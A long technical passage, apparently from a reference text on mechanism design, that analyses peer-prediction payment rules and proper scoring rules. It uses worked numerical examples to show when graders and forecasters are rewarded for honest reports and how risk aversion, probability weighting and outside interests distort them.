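If both graders are honest, each earns the sum of the diagonal entries, 0.06 + 0.05 + 0.17 = 0.28. When her peer is honest, a grader's payment is the sum of one entry from each row, taken from the column of the grade she reports. The largest entry in each row is on the diagonal, so honesty is her only best reply, and the rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh is strictly proper here. For example, a grader who reports 1 when she sees 2 gets 0.03 instead of 0.05, which lowers her payment to 0.26.

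If both graders write "1" whenever they see 1 or 2, they earn the sum of the four cells in the top left corner plus the 0.17 for grade 3, which comes to 0.34. This is also an equilibrium. When the peer merges the two grades, a grader who sees 2 earns 0.08 by writing "1", nothing by writing "2" and −0.08 by writing "3". The rule is therefore neither strongly truthful nor informed truthful, even though neither grader would gain by merging the grades while the other reports honestly. Shnayder and colleagues prove in general that this rule is not strongly truthful when Δ is symmetric and the signals are not categorical.

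The payer still learns from the merged reports which essays deserve a 3, but the graders hide the difference between 1 and 2. Neighbouring grades on any ordered scale are naturally positively correlated, so the same temptation to merge grades arises on the five-point scale from the first example in this reference.

### The Correlated Agreement rule

Shnayder and colleagues remove the temptation by changing what counts as a match. Their *Correlated Agreement* rule uses the same bonus and penalty tasks but counts two reports as matching whenever their entry in Δ is positive. With the three grades above, a 1 and a 2 match, while a 3 matches only another 3.

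Honest graders now earn the sum of all the positive cells (the four in the top left corner and the 0.17), which is 0.34. No strategies can earn more, because leaving out a positive cell or including a negative one would lower the total. This argument works for any Δ.

An uninformed strategy earns zero in expectation. If a grader always gives the same report, whether it matches depends only on the peer's signal, so her expected payment is a sum of whole columns of Δ, each of which adds up to zero. The rule is therefore informed truthful whenever signals are related at all.

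In the three-grade example, the Correlated Agreement rule is not strictly proper. Merging grades 1 and 2 also earns 0.34, whether both graders do it or only one, and so does swapping the two grades or tossing a coin between them. Shnayder and colleagues do not consider this a serious fault. Theorists usually insist on strict properness because a flat payment is also proper, and because agents need a reason to acquire information. Unlike a flat payment, the Correlated Agreement rule pays agents more if they do the work. Still, a payer who wants to know which essays deserve a 1 and which a 2 would have to rely on the graders to tell the truth when it pays them nothing extra.

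The tie arises because the rows of Δ for grades 1 and 2 have the same pattern of signs. On a five-point scale where each grade is positively correlated only with itself and its neighbours, every row has a different pattern. A grader who sees 1 and writes "2" would then also match a peer who sees 3, and the entry for 1 and 3 is negative. Shnayder and colleagues find that the Correlated Agreement rule is strongly truthful in this case.

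The payer needs to know only the signs of the entries in Δ. It can estimate them from the reports by splitting the tasks into two halves and using each half to decide which pairs of reports count as a match in the other. Agents can influence the estimate by misreporting, but the signs estimated from honest reports already allow the highest payment. Shnayder and colleagues show that with enough tasks, the chance that any strategies earn noticeably more than honesty becomes as small as the payer likes. The number of tasks in their bound grows with the cube of the number of signals.

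Shnayder and colleagues prove that for some distributions no table of scores is strongly truthful, even if the payer knows Δ exactly. Their proof assumes that the two confusable signals have equal entries on the diagonal of Δ, but the reasoning extends to the example above. A more refined table, such as one that pays a little when one report is 1 and the other is 2 and more when they match exactly, therefore would not separate grades 1 and 2.

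Because the rows and columns of Δ add up to zero, the payer can set every score that involves grade 3 to zero without changing any expected payment, as long as it adjusts the other scores to compensate. This leaves a score a for two 1s, a score d for two 2s, and scores b and c for the two mixed pairs. The relevant expected payments are:

- Honesty: 0.06a + 0.03(b + c) + 0.05d
- Both graders write "1" for 1 and 2: 0.17a
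- Both graders write "2" for 1 and 2: 0.17d
- One grader swaps 1 and 2 while the other is honest: 0.03(a + d) + 0.055(b + c), averaged over which grader swaps

Honest reporting pays more than both kinds of merging only if b + c is more than twice the larger of a and d. But mixed pairs then pay so much that at least one grader earns more by swapping than by reporting honestly, so honesty is no longer a best reply.

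### More agents and added predictions

Kong and colleagues study a single question with two possible signals and many agents, and they assume that the payer knows the distribution of signals. They start from the method of Miller and colleagues, which has between seven and nine equilibria in this setting. In one of their examples, a restaurant satisfies each customer with a probability between 40 and 80 percent. Under a version of Brier's rule, honest reviewers earn about 0.52 on average, while reviewers who always say they were satisfied earn 0.715.

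To make honesty the best-paid equilibrium, Kong and colleagues first choose a scoring rule under which it pays more than every equilibrium except those in which everyone gives the same constant report. Then they fine each agent whenever all the *other* agents give the same report. An agent's own report doesn't affect this fine, so the set of equilibria stays the same. Agents who all give one constant report pay the fine every time, but honest agents in a large group almost never do. The method cannot work with two agents. If the probability of one answer can be anywhere from 50 to 90 percent, they calculate that the method needs at most 30 agents.

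Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum instead asks each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. As Schoenebeck and Yu restate it, the payment for the answer is the logarithm of the share of people who gave it, minus the logarithm of the share that another participant predicted. If 40 percent of people call an essay weak and the other participant predicted 30 percent, those who call it weak earn ln(0.40/0.30), or about 0.29. A second payment uses the logarithmic rule to reward accurate predictions.

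People who hold an opinion tend to see it as evidence that others share it, so they expect it to be more common than others predict. Honesty is therefore their best choice, even if they expect to be in the minority. If everyone gives the same answer and everyone predicts this, the answer earns nothing. The payer doesn't need to know the distribution of signals, but the proof of strong truthfulness requires infinitely many participants whose signals follow the same pattern.

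Schoenebeck and Yu's mechanism needs only three participants, who may differ in how they form their opinions. Two of them, graders A and B, mark the same essay. The third, the *expert*, predicts A's mark, sees B's mark, and then predicts A's mark again, earning a logarithmic score for each prediction. In one version of the mechanism, B receives the score of the second prediction minus three times the score of the first. The subtraction does not affect what B should report, because the expert makes the first prediction before seeing B's mark. Grader A receives nothing, but a random draw decides which grader is A and which is B, so both have a reason to be honest.

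In total, the three receive twice the improvement in the expert's score. When the agents are honest, the expected improvement equals the *mutual information* between the two marks given what the expert already knows, which measures how much knowing one mark helps predict the other. Distorting a report can never increase mutual information, so no other equilibrium has a higher total payment.

Honesty can maximize this total without being best for every agent. Under the logarithmic rule, an honest expert expects a negative score. If both graders always write "good", the expert can predict the mark perfectly and earns zero, so the expert would prefer that equilibrium even though the group as a whole earns less. Schoenebeck and Yu note that each agent can play all three parts. If they do, and their signals follow a symmetric pattern, honesty pays each of them the most among equilibria in which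 all use the same strategy.

In the other version, the payer rewards the grader whose mark the expert predicts, and the reward equals the improvement in that prediction. This version depends on a special property of the logarithmic rule. In an example from Schoenebeck and Yu, the same design with Brier's rule pays 0.088 for honesty and 0.099 for misreporting one of the signals.

### Honesty whatever the peer does

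All of these mechanisms make honesty a best reply to honest peers, but a *dominantly truthful* mechanism makes it a best reply whatever the peers do, so an agent does not need to predict their behavior. The definition in *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) also requires honesty to earn strictly more than an uninformed strategy when the others are honest, because otherwise a flat payment would qualify.

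Earlier mechanisms achieved this exactly only with an unlimited number of tasks. Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, introduced one that needs only two tasks for each possible answer, so four for a yes-or-no question and six for three grades. Its expected payment is proportional to the square of the determinant of the table of joint probabilities. For two signals, the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two. When an agent distorts her reports, this determinant is multiplied by the determinant of her strategy, written as a table of the probabilities of each report after each signal. The strategy's determinant always lies between −1 and 1, so distortion cannot raise her expected payment.

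For the three grades above, the determinant is 0.0021. Merging two grades leaves one row of the table of reports empty, which makes the determinant zero, so the graders who earned 0.34 by merging under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule would expect to earn nothing. The payer can estimate the squared determinant by splitting six essays into two groups of three, counting the pairs of grades in each group, and multiplying the determinants of the two tables of counts. The result is always 1, 0 or −1. If the payer multiplies it by a dollar, honest graders expect to earn only about 0.016 cents.

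If the peer always gives the same report, the determinant is zero whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to read the essays. If only the agent swaps two grades, the determinant changes sign but her expected payment stays the same. The mechanism is therefore informed truthful when the determinant is not zero, but it is neither strictly proper nor strongly truthful by the definitions of Shnayder and colleagues.

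*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) shows that such ties are unavoidable if honesty is to be a best reply for every distribution of signals. An agent who swaps labels while the others report honestly produces the same reports as an honest agent in a world where her signals have the opposite names. Honesty must pay at least as much as swapping in both worlds, so the two must pay the same. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule can punish a lone swap because they assume that signals are positively correlated.

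Kong also proves that the number of tasks cannot be reduced. The proof applies to mechanisms that pay nothing on average for unrelated reports and under which no agent gains by distorting her reports in the same way on every task, whatever the distribution. If both agents have n possible signals, any such mechanism needs at least 2n tasks to pay honest agents anything on average. If one agent gives a rating from one to five and the other only says yes or no, the expected payment of the agent with five options must be zero, however many tasks there are. Four tasks are enough for any number of signals if the payer only needs to deter relabelling, uninformed reports and random mixtures of the two, but this weaker guarantee does not cover merging.

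## Agents who do not simply maximise their expected payment

The derivation of strict properness assumed that the agent maximises expected utility, that its utility is linear in the payment, and that it cares about its report only because the report affects the payment. When one of these assumptions fails, the agent usually still has a best report, but it may not be the honest one. For the quadratic rule, a short calculation shows how far the best report differs from the agent's belief. Peer-prediction mechanisms have the same problems because they rely on the same assumptions about each agent.

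### Risk aversion

In an example from Liu and Saona, an analyst believes that a project will succeed with probability 0.75. An investor pays her 100[1 − (q − x)²], where q is the probability she reports and x is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, while a report of 0.5 pays 75 either way. A risk-averse analyst gains less utility from each extra dollar than from the one before, so the risk of receiving only 43.75 makes honesty much less attractive to her.

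Write u for her utility function, a for the payment if the project succeeds and b for the payment if it fails. Her expected utility is p·u(a) + (1 − p)·u(b). Raising the report q slightly increases a at the rate 200(1 − q) and reduces b at the rate 200q. An extra dollar adds u′(a) to her utility after a success and u′(b) after a failure. At the best report, the expected gain from raising q further equals the expected loss:

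p(1 − q)·u′(a) = (1 − p)q·u′(b)

Rearranging gives

q/(1 − q) = [p/(1 − p)] · u′(a)/u′(b)

The left-hand side is the odds the analyst reports, and p/(1 − p) is the odds she believes. A risk-neutral analyst values every dollar equally, so the last factor is one and she reports her belief. If she is risk averse and reports more than one half, success pays more than failure, so an extra dollar is worth less to her after a success. The last factor is then below one, and she reports lower odds than she believes.

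If her utility is the square root of the payment, the last factor is √(b/a) and the equation holds at q ≈ 0.69. She then receives about $91 or $52. Her expected payment is about 30 cents lower than if she reported honestly, but her worst payment is about eight dollars higher.

Even a very risk-averse analyst does not move her report all the way to one half. At that report both payments are 75, so the last factor is one, and a small step towards her belief raises her expected payment while adding almost no risk. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012) prove in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion* that the best report lies strictly between one half and the belief, unless the belief is zero, one half or one. The more risk averse the agent, the closer the report is to one half.

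Changing to another strictly proper rule does not solve the problem. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, derive the same condition for every smooth strictly proper rule. In Savage's construction, a small increase in q raises one payment in proportion to 1 − q and lowers the other in proportion to q. Both changes are also proportional to the curvature of G at q, so the curvature cancels out of the condition. The choice of rule affects the condition only through the values of a and b.

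With more than two outcomes, risk aversion pulls the reported probabilities closer to each other, but not always closer to equality. In an example from Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, a forecaster who believes that three outcomes have probabilities of 30, 5 and 65 percent reports about 35, 14 and 51, so the first probability moves from below one third to above it. A payer can tell which of two reports by the same forecaster reflects the higher belief when there are only two outcomes, but with three or more, a firm that takes the reports at face value may rank a project with worse prospects above one with better prospects.

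### Why smaller payments may not help

Smaller payments do not change what the analyst with square-root utility reports, although Savage hoped they would keep the nonlinearity of utility from mattering. Multiplying every payment by the same number leaves √(b/a) unchanged, so she reports 69 percent whether the maximum is a hundred dollars or one cent.

Armantier and Treich show that the effect of scaling payments depends on *relative risk aversion*, which measures how strongly an agent dislikes risks that are proportional to the amount at stake. Smaller payments reduce the distortion if relative risk aversion rises with the amount, and make it worse if relative risk aversion falls. With square-root utility, relative risk aversion is constant, so scaling the payments does not change the distortion.

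Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller analyse the logarithmic rule for an agent with exponential utility, whose utility from a payment z is −exp(−αz), where α measures risk aversion. If the payer multiplies the logarithmic score by B, the agent reports the odds they believe raised to the power 1/(1 + αB). When αB is one, an agent who believes an event has a 75 percent chance reports 63 percent. Cutting B to a quarter of that value raises the report to 71 percent.

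These calculations assume that the agent has no money besides the payment. An analyst with savings of 10,000 dollars and square-root utility of her total wealth would shift her report by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Small payments therefore barely distort the reports of agents who judge them as part of their total wealth. However, Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller point to experiments in which people were clearly risk averse even about small gambles. This is hard to explain unless people judge such gambles largely in isolation, and if they do, keeping payments small does much less to prevent distorted reports.

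### Weighted probabilities and dreaded losses

Agents may also not maximise expected utility. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory describes people who give unlikely results too much weight and very likely results too little. Suppose the analyst values money linearly but gives success a weight of w(p) and failure a weight of 1 − w(p). The derivation for the quadratic rule still works with w(p) in place of p, so her best report is w(p). *Lossed in translation* (Offerman and Palley, 2015) cites a set of estimates in which a 75 percent chance of the better result has a weight of about 0.60, so the analyst would report about 60 percent.

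Offerman and Palley also want to explain why many people report exactly one half when their beliefs are only moderately far from it, which smooth risk aversion cannot do. In their model, the agent compares the payment with what she expected, and a shortfall hurts her more than an equal surplus pleases her. In the simplest version, each dollar of shortfall counts λ times as much as a dollar of surplus.

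If the analyst reports more than one half, failure brings the shortfall, so she acts as if the odds of success were p/(1 − p) divided by λ. Tversky and Kahneman estimated λ at 2.25, which turns her odds of 3 to 1 into 4 to 3 and her report into 57 percent. If her belief is 60 percent, the adjusted odds are 2 to 3, so she has no reason to report more than one half. Reporting less than one half is no better, because success then brings the shortfall. She does best to report exactly one half, as she would for any belief between about 31 and 69 percent. The payer can't tell these beliefs apart, because they all lead to the same report.

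Offerman and Palley propose a modified quadratic rule in which a report of one half scores zero and the payer divides every negative score by a fixed number. In the simple version of the model, if this number equals λ, the division exactly offsets the extra weight on the shortfall, so honest reporting is again the best choice.

### Rules for every degree of risk aversion

Liu and Saona prove that a payer who does not know how risk averse an agent is can learn very little from a rule that makes honesty best whatever the agent's degree of risk aversion. They consider agents with exponential utility and all positive degrees of risk aversion, and require only that no other report be better than the honest one.

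The proof begins with an extremely risk-averse agent, who considers only the lowest payment each report could bring. All reports strictly between zero and one must have the same lowest payment, since otherwise this agent would always choose a report with a higher one. If two of these reports pay that amount after the same outcome, they must also pay the same as each other after the other outcome, or every agent would prefer the one that pays more. There can therefore be at most two pairs of payments, one with the low amount after success and one with the low amount after failure. If there are two, agents must switch between them at a belief of one half, whatever their risk aversion, so the higher amount must be the same in both.

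Only two kinds of rule remain, apart from some freedom in what the payer offers for reports of exactly zero or one. The first pays amounts that do not depend on the report. The second pays a fixed amount if the outcome reported as likelier occurs and a smaller fixed amount if it does not, much like the earlier scheme that paid a dollar for naming the winner. Neither makes reporting the exact probability strictly best for the agent. To achieve that, the payer must either know more about the agent or pay partly by lottery.

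### Adjusting the rule to a known utility function

If the payer knows the agent's utility function, it can choose payments that make the agent's utility follow a strictly proper rule. For the analyst with square-root utility, the investor would pay 100[1 − (q − x)²]². Her utility is the square root of this payment, which is ten times the quadratic score, so honesty maximises her expected utility. An honest report of 75 percent now pays about 88 after a success and 19 after a failure.

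This remedy is meant to correct excessive caution, but it can cause exaggeration if the payer gets the utility function wrong. Under the adjusted rule, a risk-neutral analyst's best report is 3p − 1, or the nearest possible report if this falls outside the range from zero to one. She would therefore report certainty whenever her belief is above two thirds. With a belief of 75 percent, for example, reporting certainty earns her 75 on average, while an honest report earns about 71.

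Another approach is to keep the original rule and correct the reports afterwards. In *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, Sonnemans and Offerman (2001) have each person choose among the quadratic rule's pairs of payments when the probabilities are known, for example from the roll of a ten-sided die. If someone chooses the pair for a report of 70 percent when the true chance is 80 percent, the researcher reads that person's later reports of 70 percent as beliefs of 80 percent. This correction works whether the distortion comes from the utility of money or from the weighting of probabilities. *A truth serum for non-Bayesians*, by Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, develops the same idea for more general theories of risk and ambiguity. The method requires every participant to make a series of extra choices, and it can't distinguish between beliefs that lead to the same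 report.

Adjusting a scoring rule to an agent's utility of money may not be enough to make honest reporting the best choice, because the agent may also weight probabilities. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* concerns this case, as its title indicates. An analyst with square-root utility who treats a 75 percent chance as 60 percent would report 60 percent under the adjusted rule.

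### Paying in chances of a prize

The *binarized scoring rule* avoids the need to know the utility function by letting the score determine the chance of winning a fixed prize. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, describe the procedure for a forecast as follows:

1. The agent reports a probability q, and the payer observes whether the event occurs.
2. The payer calculates the squared error, (q − x)².
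3. The payer draws a random number that is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and one.
4. The agent wins the prize if the squared error is below this number, and otherwise receives a smaller prize, nothing or a penalty.

The chance of winning is 1 − (q − x)², which is the quadratic score. Only two payments are possible, so the agent's expected utility is the utility of losing plus the chance of winning multiplied by the difference between the two utilities. The shape of the utility function between the two payments has no effect. The analyst wins with probability 0.8125 if she reports 75 percent, 0.809 if she reports 69 percent and 0.75 if she reports 50 percent. She does best to report honestly however risk averse she is, as long as she prefers winning to losing.

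The same method works for any strictly proper rule with bounded scores, because the payer can rescale the scores to lie between zero and one. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance*, point out that it also works when agents' payments depend on each other's reports. If honesty is an equilibrium for risk-neutral agents, it remains one when each agent's payoff is converted into a chance of winning a prize. They use Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum as an example, but its logarithmic scores are unbounded, so the payer has to replace them with a bounded alternative.

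The agent must combine its uncertainty about the event with the random draw into a single chance of winning, and must prefer a higher chance to a lower one, but it doesn't have to maximise expected utility. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout also identify weak conditions under which the procedure reveals the beliefs of some agents who violate expected utility theory. Probability weighting is then often harmless, because an agent who distorts the overall chance of winning still wants it to be as high as possible. Hossain and Okui note an exception in the original version of prospect theory, where the weights on winning and losing do not have to add up to one, so a valuable consolation prize could make a lower chance of winning look better. They therefore advise paying the loser nothing or imposing a penalty.

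The method makes payments depend more on luck. With a prize of 100 dollars and nothing for losing, the honest analyst expects 81.25 dollars, the same as under the quadratic rule, but the standard deviation of her payment rises from about 22 dollars to 39. The rule is also harder to explain. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020) found that it produced more accurate reports than the quadratic rule, but Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, in *Belief Elicitation*, found error rates above 40 percent when participants received clear information about the incentives.

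### Honesty under any increasing utility

Zhang and colleagues build the same protection into peer prediction. They require that, when the peer is honest, an honest agent has at least as high a chance of reaching every possible score as an agent using any other strategy:

Pr(honest score ≥ t) ≥ Pr(other score ≥ t) for every t

They call a mechanism with this property *stochastically dominant truthful*. The property holds exactly when honesty gives at least as much expected utility as any other strategy under every utility function that increases with the score. It therefore covers a student who wants only to reach the next letter grade and a worker who earns a bonus for passing a threshold.

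Many familiar mechanisms fail this test. The *peer truth serum*, for example, pays for matching reports and pays more when the shared answer is rare. If a fraction R of honest reports give an answer, two agents who match on it earn 1/R. In the earlier two-signal example, agents see 1 with probability 0.55 and 2 with probability 0.45, so a match pays 1.82 on the first answer and 2.22 on the second. If the peer is honest, the agent's chances are:

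| Agent's strategy | Earns 0 | Earns 1.82 | Earns 2.22 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.39 |
| Always "2" | 0.55 | 0 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

Honest reporting pays more on average, but always reporting "2" gives a better chance of the highest payment. An agent who needs at least two dollars would therefore always report "2". Zhang and colleagues make this argument for whichever answer is rarest.

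The Correlated Agreement rule can also fail for agents who mainly want to avoid a negative score. If two agents answer only two questions and each question serves once as the bonus and once as the penalty, an honest agent in the same example receives the lowest possible score 4.5 percent of the time. An agent who gives the same answer to both questions always scores zero, so agents who mainly want to avoid a negative score would prefer to do that.

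If a mechanism has bounded scores and makes honesty a best reply for risk-neutral agents, paying by lottery makes honesty a best reply for other agents too. A lottery has only two possible results, so the better strategy is the one with the higher chance of winning. But a single lottery loses most of the information in the score. Zhang and colleagues measure this with *sensitivity*, the rate at which an agent's expected score rises with effort, divided by the standard deviation of the score. If the original score is the fraction of n questions on which two agents agree, replacing it with one lottery divides its sensitivity by √n, or by ten when there are a hundred questions.

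The payer can recover part of this loss by dividing the questions into groups, holding a separate lottery for each and averaging the results. With K groups, the sensitivity is √K times that of a single lottery. The Correlated Agreement rule needs at least two questions per group, and Zhang and colleagues calculate that splitting the questions this way halves its sensitivity before the lotteries lower it further.

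For questions with two answers, they propose a more sensitive mechanism called *enforced agreement*. The payer decides in advance how many of a grader's reports should be "good". If the target is 65 out of 100 and the grader writes "good" 80 times, the payer changes 15 randomly chosen "good" reports to "bad" before counting matches with the other grader. Writing "good" too often therefore brings no advantage. The mechanism is stochastically dominant truthful for any target when the two graders' signals are positively correlated, but this guarantee doesn't hold for questions with more than two answers.

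### Outside interests

None of these remedies helps if the agent cares about the report for another reason. Suppose that the payer offers B[1 − (q − x)²] and that someone else, like the umbrella seller in the earlier example, gives the agent k dollars per unit of q, or k/100 for each percentage point. The agent's expected total is

B[1 − p(1 − p)] − B(q − p)² + kq

Raising q stops being worthwhile when 2B(q − p) = k, so the best report is

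q = p + k/(2B)

If B is ten dollars and k is two dollars, the agent reports 10 percentage points above their belief. An agent who believes the probability is 75 percent reports 85 percent, giving up ten cents of expected payment from the payer to gain twenty cents from the other party.

The report moves however small k is, because the outside gain is proportional to the size of the misreport, while the loss under the rule is proportional to its square. In this example, the first percentage point of misreporting brings in two cents and costs only a tenth of a cent. Other smooth strictly proper rules have the same weakness for beliefs between zero and one, because a tangent stays very close to the curve near the point where they touch.

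Larger payments shrink the distortion but never remove it. Doubling B halves it, and reducing it to one percentage point in this example would require raising B to 100 dollars. A payer who knew k could instead remove the distortion entirely by subtracting kq from the payment. Usually the payer does not know k, or even whether the agent wants the report to be high or low. k could also represent a non-financial interest, such as the value of pleasing a client.

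A stake in the outcome itself has a different effect from a stake in the report. If the analyst owns shares that will be worth 100 dollars if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails, and she is risk-neutral, the shares do not affect her report, because her report cannot change their value. A risk-averse analyst can use her report as insurance, because a lower report pays her more if the project fails and her shares are worthless. With square-root utility and the quadratic rule, she reports 63 percent instead of 69. Armantier and Treich prove that, under risk aversion, a bonus paid if the event occurs lowers the reported probability.

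When an agent can also bet on the project, her report can stop depending on her belief. Suppose the same analyst owns no shares but can buy tickets for 60 cents each that pay a dollar if the project succeeds. She does best to report exactly 60 percent and buy about 61 tickets. If she believed 85 percent, she would still report 60 percent but buy more tickets. At the best combination, a small change in the report and a small purchase of tickets must exchange money after failure for money after success at the same rate, which happens only when the report equals the ticket price. Armantier and Treich likewise find a range of beliefs over which the report doesn't change.

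The binarized scoring rule does not solve this problem, because the value of the prize depends on what else the agent receives. With the shares, a prize of 100 dollars raises the analyst's square-root utility by about 4.1 if the project succeeds, but by 10 if it fails. Her best report is therefore about 55 percent, which is further from her belief than under the ordinary quadratic rule. Hossain and Okui acknowledge this limitation and cite a proof by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra that no scoring rule can reveal the probability of an event in which the agent has a stake unless the payer fully knows the agent's utility function. The abstract of *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* extends this concern to lotteries and promissory notes.

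### How much a misreport costs

Strict properness requires only that every misreport cause the agent some expected loss. Fiat, Karlin and colleagues set a minimum on that loss in *Approaching Utopia* (2018). They call a mechanism *c-strongly truthful* if misreporting by a distance d lowers the agent's expected utility by at least ½cd², and they define strongly proper scoring rules in the same way. Shnayder and colleagues use "strongly truthful" differently. The definition in *Approaching Utopia* concerns the size of one agent's loss and does not rule out a group earning more by abandoning honesty together.

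The quadratic rule with a maximum of B dollars satisfies the definition with c = 2B, because misreporting by d lowers the expected payment by exactly Bd². If an outside interest gives the agent at most k dollars per unit of misreporting, any misreport larger than 2k/c leaves the agent worse off than honesty. With the earlier ten-dollar rule and two-dollar interest, this limit is 0.20, twice the agent's actual misreport.

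Fiat and colleagues apply the idea to auctions with spiteful bidders. In an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, someone who expects to lose can bid more than the item is worth to her to make the winner pay more. Their mechanism sometimes makes one bidder an offer under which any misstatement of her value is costly. This keeps bids close to the truth, but only if the spite is very weak. The maximum level of spite for which this works shrinks with the cube of the number of bidders.

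They also prove that, for values in a bounded range, a mechanism equivalent to the quadratic rule gives the largest possible c. A yes-or-no forecast with payments between zero and one dollar shows why. The slope of Savage's curve is the payment if the event occurs minus the payment if it does not, so it can rise by at most two between beliefs of zero and one. The quadratic rule spreads this rise evenly. A rule with larger penalties for errors near some beliefs than the quadratic rule must have smaller ones near others. The logarithmic rule gives larger penalties everywhere only because its payments have no lower limit.

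A payer may still prefer an uneven rule. Liu and Saona look for the rule that gives an agent the strongest incentive to gather information before answering a yes-or-no question. They find that one such rule pays the same for all reports below the agent's initial belief, and likewise for all reports above it. The agent then has a strong reason to find out whether its belief should rise or fall, but no reason to report by how much.

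Even under the quadratic rule, small errors reduce the expected payment very little. If the maximum payment is ten dollars, someone who rounds their belief to the nearest ten percent loses at most 2.5 cents in expectation.

Some agents settle for a good enough report instead of searching for the best one. An agent that accepts any report within ten cents of the maximum expected payment may state anything up to ten percentage points from its belief. To halve this range, the payer has to quadruple the payments, because the expected loss is proportional to the square of the error. If the agent instead accepts 99 percent of the maximum expected payment, scaling up the payments does not help. With a belief of 75 percent, its report may still be off by about nine points. The problem can be worse in peer prediction, where honesty often earns only slightly more than lying. In the earlier grading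 example, the difference was about three cents on a one-dollar scale.

### Agents who are indifferent to payment

The formula for outside interests also shows what happens as an agent cares less and less about the payment. Let m be the value that the agent places on each dollar from the payer, and let k now be the value it places on each unit by which the report rises. Suppose that the agent also dislikes misreporting, and that this dislike grows with the square of the distance from its belief, multiplied by h. The best report is then

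q = p + k/[2(mB + h)]

or the nearest possible report if this lies outside the range from zero to one. The payment and the dislike of misreporting enter in the same way, so the payer cannot tell from an honest report which of the two produced it.

If m is zero, B disappears from the formula, so raising the payment cannot change the report. An agent with some dislike of misreporting and no outside interest is still honest, but it would be equally honest for a flat fee. In an experiment by Sonnemans and Offerman, participants who received a flat fee made good judgements. An agent with an outside interest and no dislike of misreporting reports one of the extremes, whatever the payment.

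If m, h and k are all zero, every report is equally good for the agent. The rule is still strictly proper, since honest reporting still has the highest expected payment.

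## What agents must believe and expect of one another

In peer prediction, strict properness makes honest reporting an agent's best choice only when its peers also report honestly. So if the payer draws each agent's peer at random from a large group, the agent has to estimate what share of the group will report honestly.

### How many honest peers are enough

In the two-signal example, an agent who sees 2 expects an honest peer to have seen 2 as well with probability 2/3. Suppose that a share x of peers always say "1" and the rest are honest. Under output agreement, saying "2" then produces a match with probability (1 − x) × 2/3, and saying "1" produces one otherwise. Honesty is the better choice only if

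(1 − x) × 2/3 > 1/2

which means that x must be below one quarter. Beyond that point, an agent who sees 2 gains by saying "1" as well, and every agent who does so raises x further.

Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, an honest agent earns 0.195 on average from an honest peer, nothing from a peer who always gives the same report, and −0.195 from a peer who swaps the labels. If a share z of peers give constant reports and a share y swap, her expected payment is

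0.195(1 − z − y) − 0.195y = 0.195(1 − z − 2y)

Swapping earns the negative of what honesty earns, and a constant report earns nothing. Honesty is therefore the best reply whenever honest peers outnumber those who swap. Constant reporters reduce the payment for honesty, but they never make another strategy better as long as some peers are honest. If there are no constant reporters, swapping is the best reply when more than half of peers swap.

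The table gives the share of such peers at which honesty stops being the best reply, if all the others are honest:

| What these peers do | Output agreement | Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always say "1" | 25% | never |
| Always say "2" | 31% | never |
| Toss a fair coin | never | never |
| Swap labels | 50% | 50% |

With more than two signals, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule is less robust. In the earlier example with three grades, a grader who sees a 2 and writes "1" loses 0.02 if her peer is honest, but gains 0.08 if her peer also writes "1" for a 2. She does better to write "1" once a fifth of her peers do this. The original method of Miller and colleagues has a similar limit. With the logarithmic rule and the essay numbers used earlier, a grader with a bad impression does better to write "good" once just under a fifth of her peers always write it.

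Agents who intend to report honestly can also end up misreporting because of what they expect of each other. Waggoner and Chen give an example in which two agents earn a reward for naming the same answer, A or B. The right answer is A in 40 percent of cases. The first agent can always tell which it is, but the second recognises B in only 25 percent of all cases. The answer is B in another 35 percent of cases, but she cannot distinguish these from the cases where it is A. When she can't tell, A is slightly more likely, so her honest report is A. When the first agent sees B, he therefore expects her to say A with probability 35/60, or 58 percent, and says A himself. Since he now always says A, she does best to always say A too. As a result, both report A even in the 25 percent of cases where both know the answer is B.

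The difficulty is greatest for experts. If an agent can distinguish two cases that look the same to all her peers, their reports are the same in both, so no payment based on those reports can make it strictly better for her to report which case she sees. Waggoner and Chen use this to prove that no mechanism works for every group. They also show that output agreement can elicit the best answer based on what all the agents know, and know that the others know.

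### Choosing among equilibria

Even under a strongly truthful rule, an agent who expects her peers to ignore their signals has no reason to use her own. Maximising expected payment doesn't determine what she should expect her peers to do, so game theorists have proposed further principles.

One equilibrium *payoff-dominates* another if every agent earns more in it. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten also defined *risk dominance*, which concerns how safe a strategy is when an agent is unsure what the other will do. In a symmetric game with two agents and two strategies, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose strategy earns more on average against a peer who is equally likely to use either strategy.

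Under output agreement, always saying "1" beats honesty by both standards. It pays 1.00 instead of 0.70 when both agents do it. Against a peer who is equally likely to be honest or to say "1", it earns 0.775, while honesty earns 0.625. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, honesty beats a constant report by both standards. Honesty earns 0.195 against an honest peer and 0.0975 against one who is equally likely to be honest or to make the constant report, while the constant report earns nothing in either case. Under both rules, honesty and swapping the labels tie by both standards.

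A *focal point*, in Thomas Schelling's sense, is an equilibrium that people choose because it stands out. Two people who must meet in a city but have not agreed where may both go to its best-known landmark. Miller and colleagues expect honesty to be focal. Agents are asked for an honest answer, whereas those who want to give a constant report must agree on which one. The payer can also help make honesty focal. Kong and colleagues note that a real surveyor has every reason to prime participants to answer truthfully. Waggoner and Chen note that the ESP Game matches players at random, so they can coordinate only on the picture.

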